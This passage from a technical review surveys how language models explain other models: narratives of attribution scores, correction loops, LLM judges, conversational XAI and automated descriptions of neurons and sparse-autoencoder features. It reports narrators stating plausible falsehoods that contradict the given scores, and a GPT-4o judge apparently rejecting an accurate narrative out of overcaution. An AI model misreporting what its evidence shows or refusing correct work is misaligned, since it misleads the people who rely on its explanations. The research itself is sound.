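| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

In 86 percent of the sign errors, the narrative gave something in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. The paper calls such statements plausible falsehoods. For example, one to five years of work experience counted in every employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed the sign in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated longer experience as better. More women than men in the data had one to five years of experience. As a result, GPT-4o-mini got the direction of the most important input right for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men, a difference that an average accuracy would not show.

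*How good is my story?* produced the same behaviour deliberately by reversing every sign in the table. Depending on the narrator, 15 to 31 percent of the signs in the resulting narratives were the original ones instead of the reversed ones in the prompt. With unaltered tables, at most about 4 percent of signs were wrong. The narrators evidently replaced some entries that contradicted common sense, such as past failures improving a student's chances. Narratives are therefore least reliable when the target model has learned something unexpected, which is when an explanation is most useful.

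Stricter prompts are not enough to prevent this. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small language model, Phi-2, only the strongest inputs behind a credit decision and the sign of each one's effect, and told it to avoid jargon and numbers. In the case they audited, the narrative reversed three of the four signs. One case doesn't give an error rate, and Phi-2 is far weaker than current models. They also found that the sign for income was positive for about half of applicants and negative for the rest, so a language model that falls back on general knowledge will often get the direction of such an input wrong.

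### Claims that the table can't settle

The extractor also collects the reasons that a narrator adds, such as "aggressive play is not appreciated in football". These have no counterpart in the table, so *How good is my story?* tried to assess them by perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model finds a sentence:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Each p is the probability that the language model gave to the next token. For one model, "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 reasons to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42 of them.

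The measure failed on real narratives. Reversing the signs in the table did not consistently raise the perplexity of the added reasons, and lowered it for two of the four narrators. A language model can usually produce a plausible reason for either sign. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* adds that empty, repetitive text can have perplexity as low as that of real explanations, or lower.

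It helps to ask what evidence each claim would need. If a claim is about how the score would change, software can test it by running the target model again. Software can also delete claims that no run could confirm, such as those about an applicant's life.

FAX, a system from *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), automates such tests by checking each claim in a draft with explanation tools. The paper measured faithfulness on ordinary models and on models retrained without the input that a language model would most expect to matter. Random explanations would score 0.5. A plain language model scored 0.74 on the ordinary models and 0.60 on the altered ones, so much of its apparent faithfulness came from good guesses. FAX scored 0.70 on the ordinary models and 0.71 on the altered ones. A similar system without the verification step scored 0.71 and 0.67, so verification helped only on the altered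 models, where common sense was misleading.

### Returning the errors to the narrator

Once software has a list of errors, it can send them back for correction. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* built such a loop and tested it on 100 narratives about predictions from five data sets. Each narrative described four inputs. About 30 of the narratives contained at least one error. In each of up to three rounds, an extractor and a rule find the errors, and the narrator revises the text. In the simplest version, the feedback names only the input and the type of error. Another version adds a critic, which looks up the correct entry and states what to change. The critic can be a fixed rule or a language model that summarises the rule's output.

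Five language models each ran the whole loop, acting as both extractor and narrator. The table gives the percentage of wrong ranks and signs before and after revision with the rule-based critic, and the number of narratives that still had errors at the end:

| Language model | Wrong ranks, before → after | Wrong signs, before → after | Narratives with errors left, rule-based critic | Narratives with errors left, no critic |
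|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.5 → 4.0 | 4.3 → 0.3 | 8 | 3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 9.3 → 2.0 | 4.8 → 1.0 | 5 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 11.5 → 3.2 | 3.7 → 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 → 7.0 | 6.0 → 1.0 | 12 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 8.8 → 2.2 | 4.0 → 2.0 | 7 | 14 |

Wrong values were rare from the start, at 1 percent or less. Claude and GPT-5 could work out the correction from the original table in their prompt, while the other three models needed the critic to supply it.

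All five models started from the same 100 narratives, but the "before" figures for ranks range from 8.8 to 15.3 percent because the extractors interpreted the text differently. Many narratives describe one effect as "slight" and another as "minor", without making clear which is larger. When the researchers allowed ten rounds, most of the remaining errors were extraction mistakes, including six of Claude's eight. A majority vote among all five extractors helped most of the models, but with the language-model critic it raised DeepSeek's error count from 5 to 9, because DeepSeek was the best extractor and the others outvoted it.

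Extraction mistakes can also make the results look better than they are. The loop stops when the extractor finds no errors, so if it misses an error, the revision ends and the narrative counts as a success. The researchers did not look for such cases and relied on the earlier test, in which GPT-4o caught all 60 faulty narratives.

Asking for better writing at the same time undid much of the benefit. One version of the loop added an agent that suggested ways to improve the text's flow, such as grouping all the favourable inputs together. With Claude, wrong ranks then rose from 9.5 to 14 percent, and 28 narratives still had errors at the end, compared with 9 without that agent. It makes sense to edit for style first and run the check last.

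### Language models as judges

A simpler approach is to show a language model both the narrative and the table and ask for a grade. Zytek and colleagues used GPT-4o in this way to grade Explingo's narratives, with these rules:

- **Accuracy** is 0 or 1, and a narrative can omit inputs without losing the point.
- **Completeness** is 0 if an input is missing, 1 if only a value or direction is missing, and 2 if everything is there.
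- **Fluency** runs from 0 to 4, based on as many as five handwritten examples.
- **Conciseness** comes from a word count. A narrative gets 4 up to a chosen number of words per input, and the grade falls steadily to 0 at twice that number.

Zytek and colleagues compared the grader with human labels on 50 narratives for accuracy and 50 for completeness, and it agreed on 96 percent of each. It passed one of the 16 inaccurate narratives and rejected one of the 34 accurate ones. But they had adjusted the prompts on these same examples until agreement reached at least 95 percent, so agreement is probably lower on new narratives. Before the adjustments, the grader regularly missed a wrong direction when the values were right.

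The grader also made mistakes on other data. It marked one narrative as inaccurate even though the narrative correctly reported that broad gills and a lack of odour raised the predicted chance that a mushroom was poisonous. Zytek and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's safety training made it overcautious, but they did not test this. The software graded every narrative five times and would have raised an alert if fewer than four grades agreed. It never raised one, so at least four of the five grades agreed even when the grader was wrong.

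Zytek told MIT News that a language model checking a task often avoids mistakes it made when doing the task. This is probably true of careless slips, but less likely for plausible falsehoods, because a judge with the same expectations as the narrator may accept the same wrong sentence.

Judges also tend to favour text from their own model family, so *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* used an extractor from a company that had made none of its narrators. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* used no judges because their grades depend heavily on the prompt's wording and can be inconsistent.

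The evidence supports using a judge to detect a missing input or to compare writing styles. For numbers and directions, a language model should extract what the text states, and a rule should compare the result with the table of scores. This check still depends on a language model, but the model only has to report what the text states, and it can't adjust its answer to fit the table because it isn't given the table. A developer can also trace each reported error to a particular sentence. If a narrative keeps failing the check, the system can show a chart or a fixed template instead.

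### An accurate account of a misleading table

Now suppose the software computes the loan applicant's scores by gradient times input, which gives 0.5 for the missed payment, 0 for the high debt and 0.5 for the short history. The narrator writes that the missed payment and the short history raised the score equally and that the high debt had no effect. If the rule allows ties and zeros, the narrative scores 3 of 3 on rank, sign and value.

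The narrative is still misleading, because high debt alone would give a score of 1. Suppose the lender refuses everyone with a score of 1 or more. An applicant who believed the narrative might leave the debt unpaid, wait until the missed payment had dropped off the record and the credit history was no longer short, and be refused again. If the narrator had ignored the table and written that the debt also raised the risk, the check would have flagged that sentence, even though it is closer to how the network works.

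*How good is my story?* assumes that the SHAP table is faithful, but Pratama and Tseng's credit model shows that this can be doubtful. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but the correlation between their orderings was only 0.43 and not statistically significant. A narrative could get full marks for reporting either ranking accurately, but a reader would need to see both to learn that the order was uncertain.

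## Question-and-answer systems, and language models that produce the scores

A loan officer who reads that high debt added 0.5 to an applicant's risk score may ask whether paying off the debt would change the decision. A narrative based on attributions doesn't contain the answer, because finding it requires running the target model again. Some systems let users ask such questions and use a language model to decide which calculation to run. Some researchers have skipped the attribution method and asked a language model to produce the attribution scores.

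### Turning a question into a calculation

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that answers questions about any classifier for tabular data. Its language model only translates the user's question. If the officer asks "Would the model still refuse this applicant without the debt?", it works as follows:

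1. The language model turns the question into a short program: select this applicant, set high debt to 0, predict.
2. The software runs the program on the target model. For the applicant with all three marks, the score stays at 1.5.
3. A template puts the result into a sentence that repeats the conditions, such as "With high debt set to no, the model predicts refusal."

Other operations rank the inputs, search for counterfactuals or look for patterns in the model's mistakes. Two more retrieve the previous selection and the previous operation, so the system can handle follow-up questions like "What about people over 30?" Slack and colleagues checked the operations against 31 typical questions that Liao and others had collected from designers, and found that the operations covered 30 of them.

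While the language model writes the program, the software blocks any token that would break the rules of the programming language. The program will always run, but it may not be the one the user wanted. In a test on 536 questions that crowd workers had reworded, the best language model, T5 Large, produced exactly the right program for 64 to 77 percent of them, depending on the data set. For combinations of operations that were not in its training examples, it did so only 24 to 51 percent of the time. T5 Large is tiny by current standards, and newer models would probably do better.

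A wrong program gives a correct answer to a different question from the one asked. Suppose the lender refuses applicants who score 1 or more, all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, and the officer asks what share of those with high debt the model would refuse if none had missed a payment. The right answer is all of them, but a program that leaves out the condition about debt would give half. An officer who reads the conditions in the template's sentence might notice the mistake.

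When the user asks why the model made a prediction, the software runs KernelSHAP and four versions of LIME. It then adds small random changes to the inputs that each method ranks highest, and reports the method whose top inputs change the output most. Users therefore don't have to choose a method themselves, which few of them could do well. However, the test favours methods that measure sensitivity to small changes over those that measure contributions relative to a distant baseline.

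### Chat compared with a dashboard

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard with similar functions. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training. Each answered ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five with each interface. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient.

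| Participants | Interface | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | Dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Healthcare workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Machine learning group | Dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Machine learning group | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Seventy-three percent of the healthcare workers and 54 percent of the machine learning group said they would be more likely to use the chat in future. One person in the machine learning group preferred to look at the data themselves rather than get an answer within seconds.

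Almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important inputs for a single prediction. To answer these, participants had to open the right tab, select the right case and sort the inputs. The study is good evidence that people find facts about a model faster and more accurately by asking for them. It did not test whether they make better decisions with those facts, or whether they would notice a wrong answer.

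A chat may also make people trust the target model too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared dashboards with chat systems, some of which used language models. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, report that it found users understood the model better and trusted it more, but risked relying on it too heavily.

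### Answers without a template

Newer systems often drop the templates and let the language model word the answer freely from a computed explanation. Feustel and colleagues tested this on 20 exchanges from an earlier study, in which users asked about loan approvals and diabetes risk. The prompt contained the user's data, the prediction, the computed explanation, the earlier conversation and the question, with an instruction to use nothing else. The paper names the language model as GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another.

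Nine experts and 11 laypeople rated the new answers and the original template answers on a scale from 1 to 5, although many of them rated only some of the exchanges. Both groups found the language model's answers much more useful. The experts' average rose from 2.94 to 4.19 and the laypeople's from 2.49 to 3.94. Some of this gain may reflect poor templates, which Feustel and colleagues describe as sometimes quite technical. The ratings for factual correctness were less favourable:

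| Explanation behind the answer | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Counterfactual | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| All | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

None of the differences for laypeople was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that they found the free answers more accurate. They also didn't clearly mark down the faulty SHAP answers, and still preferred them to the templates.

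The language model's errors depended on the kind of explanation. For SHAP, the prompt described a bar chart whose axis the designers had flipped, so that positive bars pointed towards a good outcome. The model sometimes assumed the usual convention and misread the direction of an effect. A table giving each direction in words would probably prevent most of these errors. In counterfactual answers, the model sometimes added assumptions or dropped a necessary condition. For the loan applicant with all three marks, an answer that mentions only the missed payment reads well but is false, because the high debt would also have to be removed.

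The ratings can't be treated as error rates, because there were only five answers for each kind of explanation and the experts hardly agreed on which answers were correct. Even among the three experts who agreed most, agreement was 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who needs an error rate can get one by comparing the ranks and signs in each answer with the computed explanation.

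### Asking a language model for the ranking

In all these systems, the scores come from an ordinary attribution method. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for text classifiers, allows its language model only to put computed scores into words, because the model's own account of a prediction could be unfaithful.

Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?*, tried the opposite. They made small random changes to an input, ran the target model on each version, and put about 16 of the results in a prompt. The features had letters for names, so a line might read "A = 0.427, B = 0.016, C = −0.128" followed by the predicted class. They tried four kinds of prompt:

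- **Perturbation.** The language model sees the altered inputs and their outputs, and ranks the most important features.
- **Prediction.** It first has to predict the output for one more input, then rank the features.
- **Instruction.** It sees the changes in the inputs and the output. It then follows set steps: compare increases with decreases for each feature, rate the feature from 0 to 100, and insert it into a running ranking.
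- **Explanation.** It sees a few other inputs with rankings from an existing method such as LIME, and produces a ranking for a new input.

They tested these prompts on 100 cases from each of four data sets. For logistic regression, where the coefficients give a known ranking, the first three prompts found the most important feature 72 percent of the time on average, but accuracy varied widely. In a later version of the experiment, GPT-4 with a perturbation prompt was right in every credit case but in only 1 percent of reoffending cases. Two features in the reoffending model had nearly equal coefficients, and GPT-4 tended to list them in alphabetical order. Accuracy was also lower for features further down the ranking. Showing the model 64 altered inputs made the results worse, whereas LIME improves with more samples.

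Kroeger and colleagues report that, on neural networks, these rankings were about as faithful as those from LIME and gradients, and more faithful than those from SHAP. The claim about LIME and gradients holds for three of the four data sets. On the fourth, which concerns income, adding noise to the feature that LIME ranked first changed the predicted probability by 0.225, compared with 0.160 for the feature GPT-4 chose when given a perturbation prompt and 0.031 for a random feature.

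The comparison is unfair to SHAP because both tests reward sensitivity to small changes, which SHAP does not measure. For example, if an applicant's income is exactly average, its SHAP value in a logistic regression is zero even if income has the largest coefficient.

When the explanation prompt included four examples of gradient rankings, GPT-4 reproduced the correct rankings for logistic regression almost perfectly on two data sets and fairly well on the others. It could succeed by copying an example, because the gradient of a logistic regression model ranks the features in the same order for every input.

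Even a language model that reasoned perfectly from these prompts would describe only how the target model behaves near one input. For the loan applicant with all three marks, it would rank the debt last, as occlusion does.

### GPT-4o on medical abstracts

Text is harder because there are hundreds of tokens to score. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) used 200 abstracts to test GPT-4o on a classifier that predicts whether a medical study used rigorous methods. GPT-4o could call a function that masked chosen tokens and returned the classifier's new output. It first masked each token on its own, then chose 10 to 30 combinations in each of ten rounds, and finally scored the tokens in batches of 20. In one version it was given only the tokens' positions, and in the other it was also given the tokens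 and the criteria for rigorous methods.

To measure faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues masked the tokens with positive scores, highest first, and recorded the average fall in the predicted probability of "rigorous". They did the same for negative scores, where the probability should rise, and combined the two:

| Source of the scores | All tokens | Positive scores | Negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
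| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, positions and tokens | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

When Zhou and colleagues masked the tokens that GPT-4o had scored as evidence against rigour, the probability of "rigorous" fell instead of rising. Reversing the sign of every score made the overall results worse, so swapped signs don't explain the failure. GPT-4o was also the slowest method and cost about a dollar per abstract.

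GPT-4o had enough information. It had the result of masking every token plus at least 100 combinations, while SHAP needed only 86 runs of the classifier for a 512-token text. In all 200 cases, GPT-4o had initially defined importance as the change in probability after masking, so it could have copied the single-token results to produce ordinary occlusion scores. If both versions had done that, their scores would have been nearly identical, but the correlation between them was only 0.08. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o lost track of a long list of numbers.

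The study tested one 2024 model with one set of instructions and no worked examples, so it is weak evidence about the best current models. But a language model that can call the classifier and write code could run SHAP, which would be cheaper and easier to audit than estimating the scores from a long prompt.

### Ranking features without seeing the model's behaviour

Geng and colleagues found that language models copy a given ranking almost perfectly. They also asked language models to rank inputs without giving them a ranking to copy. The prompt contained a borrower's 24 named inputs and the predicted probability of default, and the language model had to choose the four inputs that mattered most. A second version of the prompt added two other borrowers with their correct top four. The table gives the average share of the four choices that matched the reference, which came from the coefficients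 of a logistic regression or from SHAP values for XGBoost. Choosing at random would give 0.17.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The task is impossible to do faithfully without examples, because many different models could give this borrower the same probability and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. The language model can only rely on what usually matters in lending. Three of the six results are well below chance, which suggests that the language models consistently chose inputs that these credit models did not rank highly.

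The improvement with two examples is weak evidence that the language models reasoned about the target model. The correct answers in the two logistic regression examples included only seven different inputs. If a borrower's true top four were always among those seven, picking four of them at random would score 0.57, more than any language model achieved.

### Telling inference from recitation

A correct ranking doesn't show whether the language model inferred it from the target model's behaviour or recited common knowledge. The meaningless feature names used by Kroeger and colleagues, which Geng and colleagues criticise, are useful here because they rule out recitation. The GPT-4o study comes close to comparing inference and recitation directly, since only one of its two versions revealed the words. The two versions' scores hardly differed, but both were too low to reveal much about how a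 language model gets rankings right.

A more informative test would keep the target model's behaviour fixed and change the names. This is a proposal, not an established procedure. For the loan network, the prompt would list all eight applicants with their scores and ask for a ranking of the inputs by average effect:

| Version of the prompt | Ranking inferred from the scores | Ranking recited from general knowledge |
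|---|---|---|
| Real names | Missed payment, high debt, short history | Probably the same |
| Letters in random order | The same columns in the same order | No basis for a ranking |
| Names of debt and history swapped | Missed payment, short history, high debt | Missed payment, high debt, short history |
| Real names, scores shuffled among applicants | Whatever the shuffled scores support | Missed payment, high debt, short history |

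The version with swapped names separates the two explanations best, because they predict opposite orders for two of the inputs. The researcher would count how often the language model's ranking follows the data, over many cases and many swaps. The swapped columns need similar values, since an "age" of 30,000 would reveal the swap. The researcher should also leave out inputs with nearly equal effects, because a tendency such as listing names alphabetically could decide the result. Software that reads only the last line of a reply would miss any caveat before it. In one of Kroeger and colleagues' examples, the reply called any conclusion from the data "purely speculative" but still listed five features, which such software would record as an ordinary ranking.

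Some influence from the names is reasonable when there are few data. An analyst with only five altered inputs would also rely partly on what is usually true of loans. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with progressively more altered inputs. If the language model is learning from the target model, the names should have less effect as the number of inputs grows.

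## Describing neurons and features in words

The loan network's inputs have names, but its neuron h1 doesn't, so describing h1 requires finding out what it responds to. A person can choose a concept and test whether the network uses it, or a language model can propose a description based on what activates the neuron. Large networks have hundreds of thousands of neurons and learned features, so researchers now mostly use language models both to write the descriptions and to check them.

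### Testing a concept that a person chooses

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures whether a concept such as "striped" pushes an image classifier towards a class such as "zebra":

1. Collect images that show the concept, and a set of random images.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations in one layer.
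3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept.
4. For each image x of the class, compute S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v, where a(x) is the layer's activations and h turns them into the class's logit. S(x) is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move towards the concept.
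5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is above zero.

Any set of images yields a vector, so the vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed the concept "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in one layer.

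In the loan network, the risk score is 1 − h1 + 0.5 h2, so its gradient with respect to the hidden neurons is (−1, 0.5). Suppose the concept is "short credit history" and the difference between average activations serves as a simple linear classifier. The averages are (0.25, 0.5) with a short history and (0.25, 0) without, so the difference, scaled to length 1, is v = (0, 1), and S is 0.5 for every applicant. The TCAV score is therefore 1 among applicants whom the lender refuses (those with a risk score of 1 or more). But two of these six kinds of applicant have no missed payment, and a short history makes no difference to their risk score because it does not raise h2 for them. TCAV measures what would happen if h2 rose.

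Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had captions, some of them incorrect, written on them. They measured how much each network relied on the captions by testing it on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

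TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) covers only concepts that someone has thought to test, so it is little help in finding a cue nobody suspected. The examples used to define a concept can also contain more than that concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the three most similar showed pinstripes, so the vector may represent suits.

### Letting a model choose the words

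MILAN, the method of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), needs no concept in advance. It takes the set E of images that activate a neuron most, masked to show only the regions where the neuron was active, and searches for the description d with the largest value of

log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The first term favours descriptions that fit the images, and the second penalises those that would fit almost anything. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 given the images and 0.1 in general, while "dog noses" has a probability of 0.05 given the images and 0.001 in general. The differences in log probability (using natural logarithms) are 0.7 and 3.9, so MILAN selects "dog noses" even though "animals" is more likely given the images. MILAN did produce "dog noses" for a neuron that a person had labelled "noses". For another neuron, it produced "diagonal lines" where the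 person had written "horizontal lines".

MILAN estimates the probabilities with two small networks, both trained on people's descriptions of neurons. According to *DeViL* (2023), there are over 50,000 of these descriptions, each based on a neuron's top 15 images. *CoSy* (2024) points out that this dependence on a labelled data set limits MILAN on other tasks.

### An explainer and a simulator

Large language models removed the need for such a data set. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure:

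1. Run GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Give these texts, with the neuron's activation on each token, to the explainer, which writes a short description.
3. Give the description and other texts, without the activations, to the simulator, which predicts the activation on every token.
4. Compute the correlation between the true activations a and the simulated ones s:

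r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

where ā and s̄ are averages. A score of 1 means that the simulation rises and falls exactly with the neuron.

The same calculation works for h1, with applicants in place of tokens. Suppose the explainer wrongly describes h1 as "active for spotless applications".

| Applicant | True activation of h1 | Simulated from "spotless" |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 1 | 1 |
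| Short history only | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.65. The correct description, "neither a missed payment nor high debt", would score 1. The wrong one would also score 1 if the test left out the applicant with only a short history, so the score depends heavily on which examples the researcher picks.

The results from May 2023 are dated, since GPT-4 was describing a model that was already four years old. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a shorter account under the same title, reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply for larger target models.

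Neurons are hard to describe partly because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Bills and colleagues searched for directions across many neurons that would be easier to describe. In one layer, these directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. The comparison favors the directions because the search adjusted each one to match the simulator's predictions, but the result is consistent with later work on learned features.

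A good correlation also doesn't show that the neuron affects the output in the way the description suggests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked the GPT-4 descriptions and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Bills and colleagues had proposed a stricter score, which measures how much GPT-2's output changes when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, but it took too much computation to use widely.

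### Detection and fuzzing

Most researchers now describe the learned features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of single neurons. An SAE can have millions of features, each active on very few tokens, so predicting an exact activation for every token wastes effort on zeros. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat a description as a yes/no classifier instead. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, sees 40 short texts with the active tokens marked and writes a description. Another language model, the scorer, then uses the description in one of two tests:

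- **Detection.** The scorer reads whole texts and decides which ones activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing.** The scorer reads texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones the description refers to.

A description that names the right words but leaves out the context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. For example, if a feature responds to "return" only in financial news, the description "the word return" identifies the right token in every active text but also matches texts about returning home. Fuzzing scores agreed best with people's ratings of the descriptions (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

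The table gives the estimated cost of scoring one feature on 100 texts, at the prices Paulo and colleagues used:

| Score | Llama 70B as scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 cents | 5.5 cents |
| Fuzzing | 0.7 cents | 6.2 cents |
| Simulation, all tokens in one run | 3.6 cents | 31.5 cents |
| Simulation, token by token | 18.7 cents | $2.19 |

Writing a description costs about 0.02 cents, so even the cheapest of these tests costs about thirty times as much.

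Typical scores are moderate. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports medians of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, where guessing gives 0.5, and concludes that most of its descriptions are faithful. The loan network gives a reason for more caution, because its "spotless" description of h1 is wrong about what the neuron detects but would also score 0.75. A scorer with that description would accept one of the two applicants that activate the neuron (50 percent) and correctly reject the other six (100 percent), which averages to 0.75.

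Scores are also hard to compare across studies. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices made in building the pipeline account for most of the variance in scores.

### Weaker activations and missing ones

If an explainer is given only a feature's strongest activations, its description covers only those. Paulo and colleagues compared this approach with drawing examples from the feature's whole activation range. Descriptions based on the top examples were concise and rarely matched inactive texts, but they missed many texts that activated the feature weakly. Testing doesn't reveal this problem if the test texts also come from the strongest activations, which was common practice. Sampling evenly across the range can instead produce a description too vague to be useful. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) sample the whole range but give extra weight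 to the rare strong activations. They also hide every token that didn't contribute to the activation, so the explainer has less to search through.

A feature can also stay inactive where its description says it should be active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature and asked for ten more like them, without using a description. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer. People judged 79 percent of the new texts that failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 percent for real activating texts, so poor imitation doesn't explain the failures. Wider SAEs, which have more features, did worse on average. Someone who uses a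 "harmful request" feature as an alarm therefore needs to know how many harmful requests fail to activate it, which a high description score doesn't show.

### What a feature does to the output

Descriptions based on activating texts cover only half of a feature's role. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together the two facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither gives alone. They propose two ways to find the output side:

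- **VocabProj** multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into logits, w = W_U LayerNorm(v). The largest entries of w are the tokens that the feature promotes. This requires no text at all.
- **TokenChange** sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random passages, and records which tokens' logits change most.

An explainer then turns the tokens into a description. To test the descriptions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature while the model wrote, then asked a language model which of three sets of text matched the feature's description. The other two sets came from amplifying other features. For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, the language model picked correctly for 49 percent of descriptions based on activating texts, 57 percent of those based on VocabProj and 55 percent of those based on TokenChange,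 compared with 33 percent by chance. Descriptions based on activating texts were usually better at predicting which inputs activate the feature. Combining the sources improved results on both tests, so it makes sense to use both when resources allow.

The tokens a feature promotes or suppresses can also help find inputs that activate it. Many features seem dead because no text in the data set activates them. Prompts built from these tokens activated 62 percent of such features in one kind of SAE, but only 9 percent in another. Both methods fail for features that no list of tokens can express, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

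*FADE* (2025) scores the input and output sides separately, because a single number can hide the reason for a failure. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which uses the same four measures, sets out how to compute them. In plain terms, they ask:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Clarity | If a language model writes texts from the description, do they activate the feature more than random texts do? |
| Responsiveness | Do existing texts that match the description activate the feature? |
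| Purity | Do the texts that activate the feature match the description, or does it also respond to other things? |
| Faithfulness | When someone amplifies the feature, does the model write text that matches the description? |

The description "spotless applications" would score well on clarity because every spotless applicant activates h1, but lower on purity because an applicant with a short history also activates it. The researcher then knows that the description is too narrow.

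In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's token embeddings to find the tokens that activate it, and its decoder weights with the output matrix to find the tokens it promotes. This method uses no texts or explainer. They count a feature as semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and it mainly affects a few tokens. By this standard, about 24 percent of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in the 9B model promote a coherent set of tokens. These exact percentages mean little because they depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. Their causal check provides stronger evidence. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer, switching off a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than switching off a comparable feature did.

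Most features fail this standard, and some may have no meaning that a list of words could capture. For example, a feature can change which earlier tokens the next attention layer attends to, and an explainer asked to describe that feature will still write a description.

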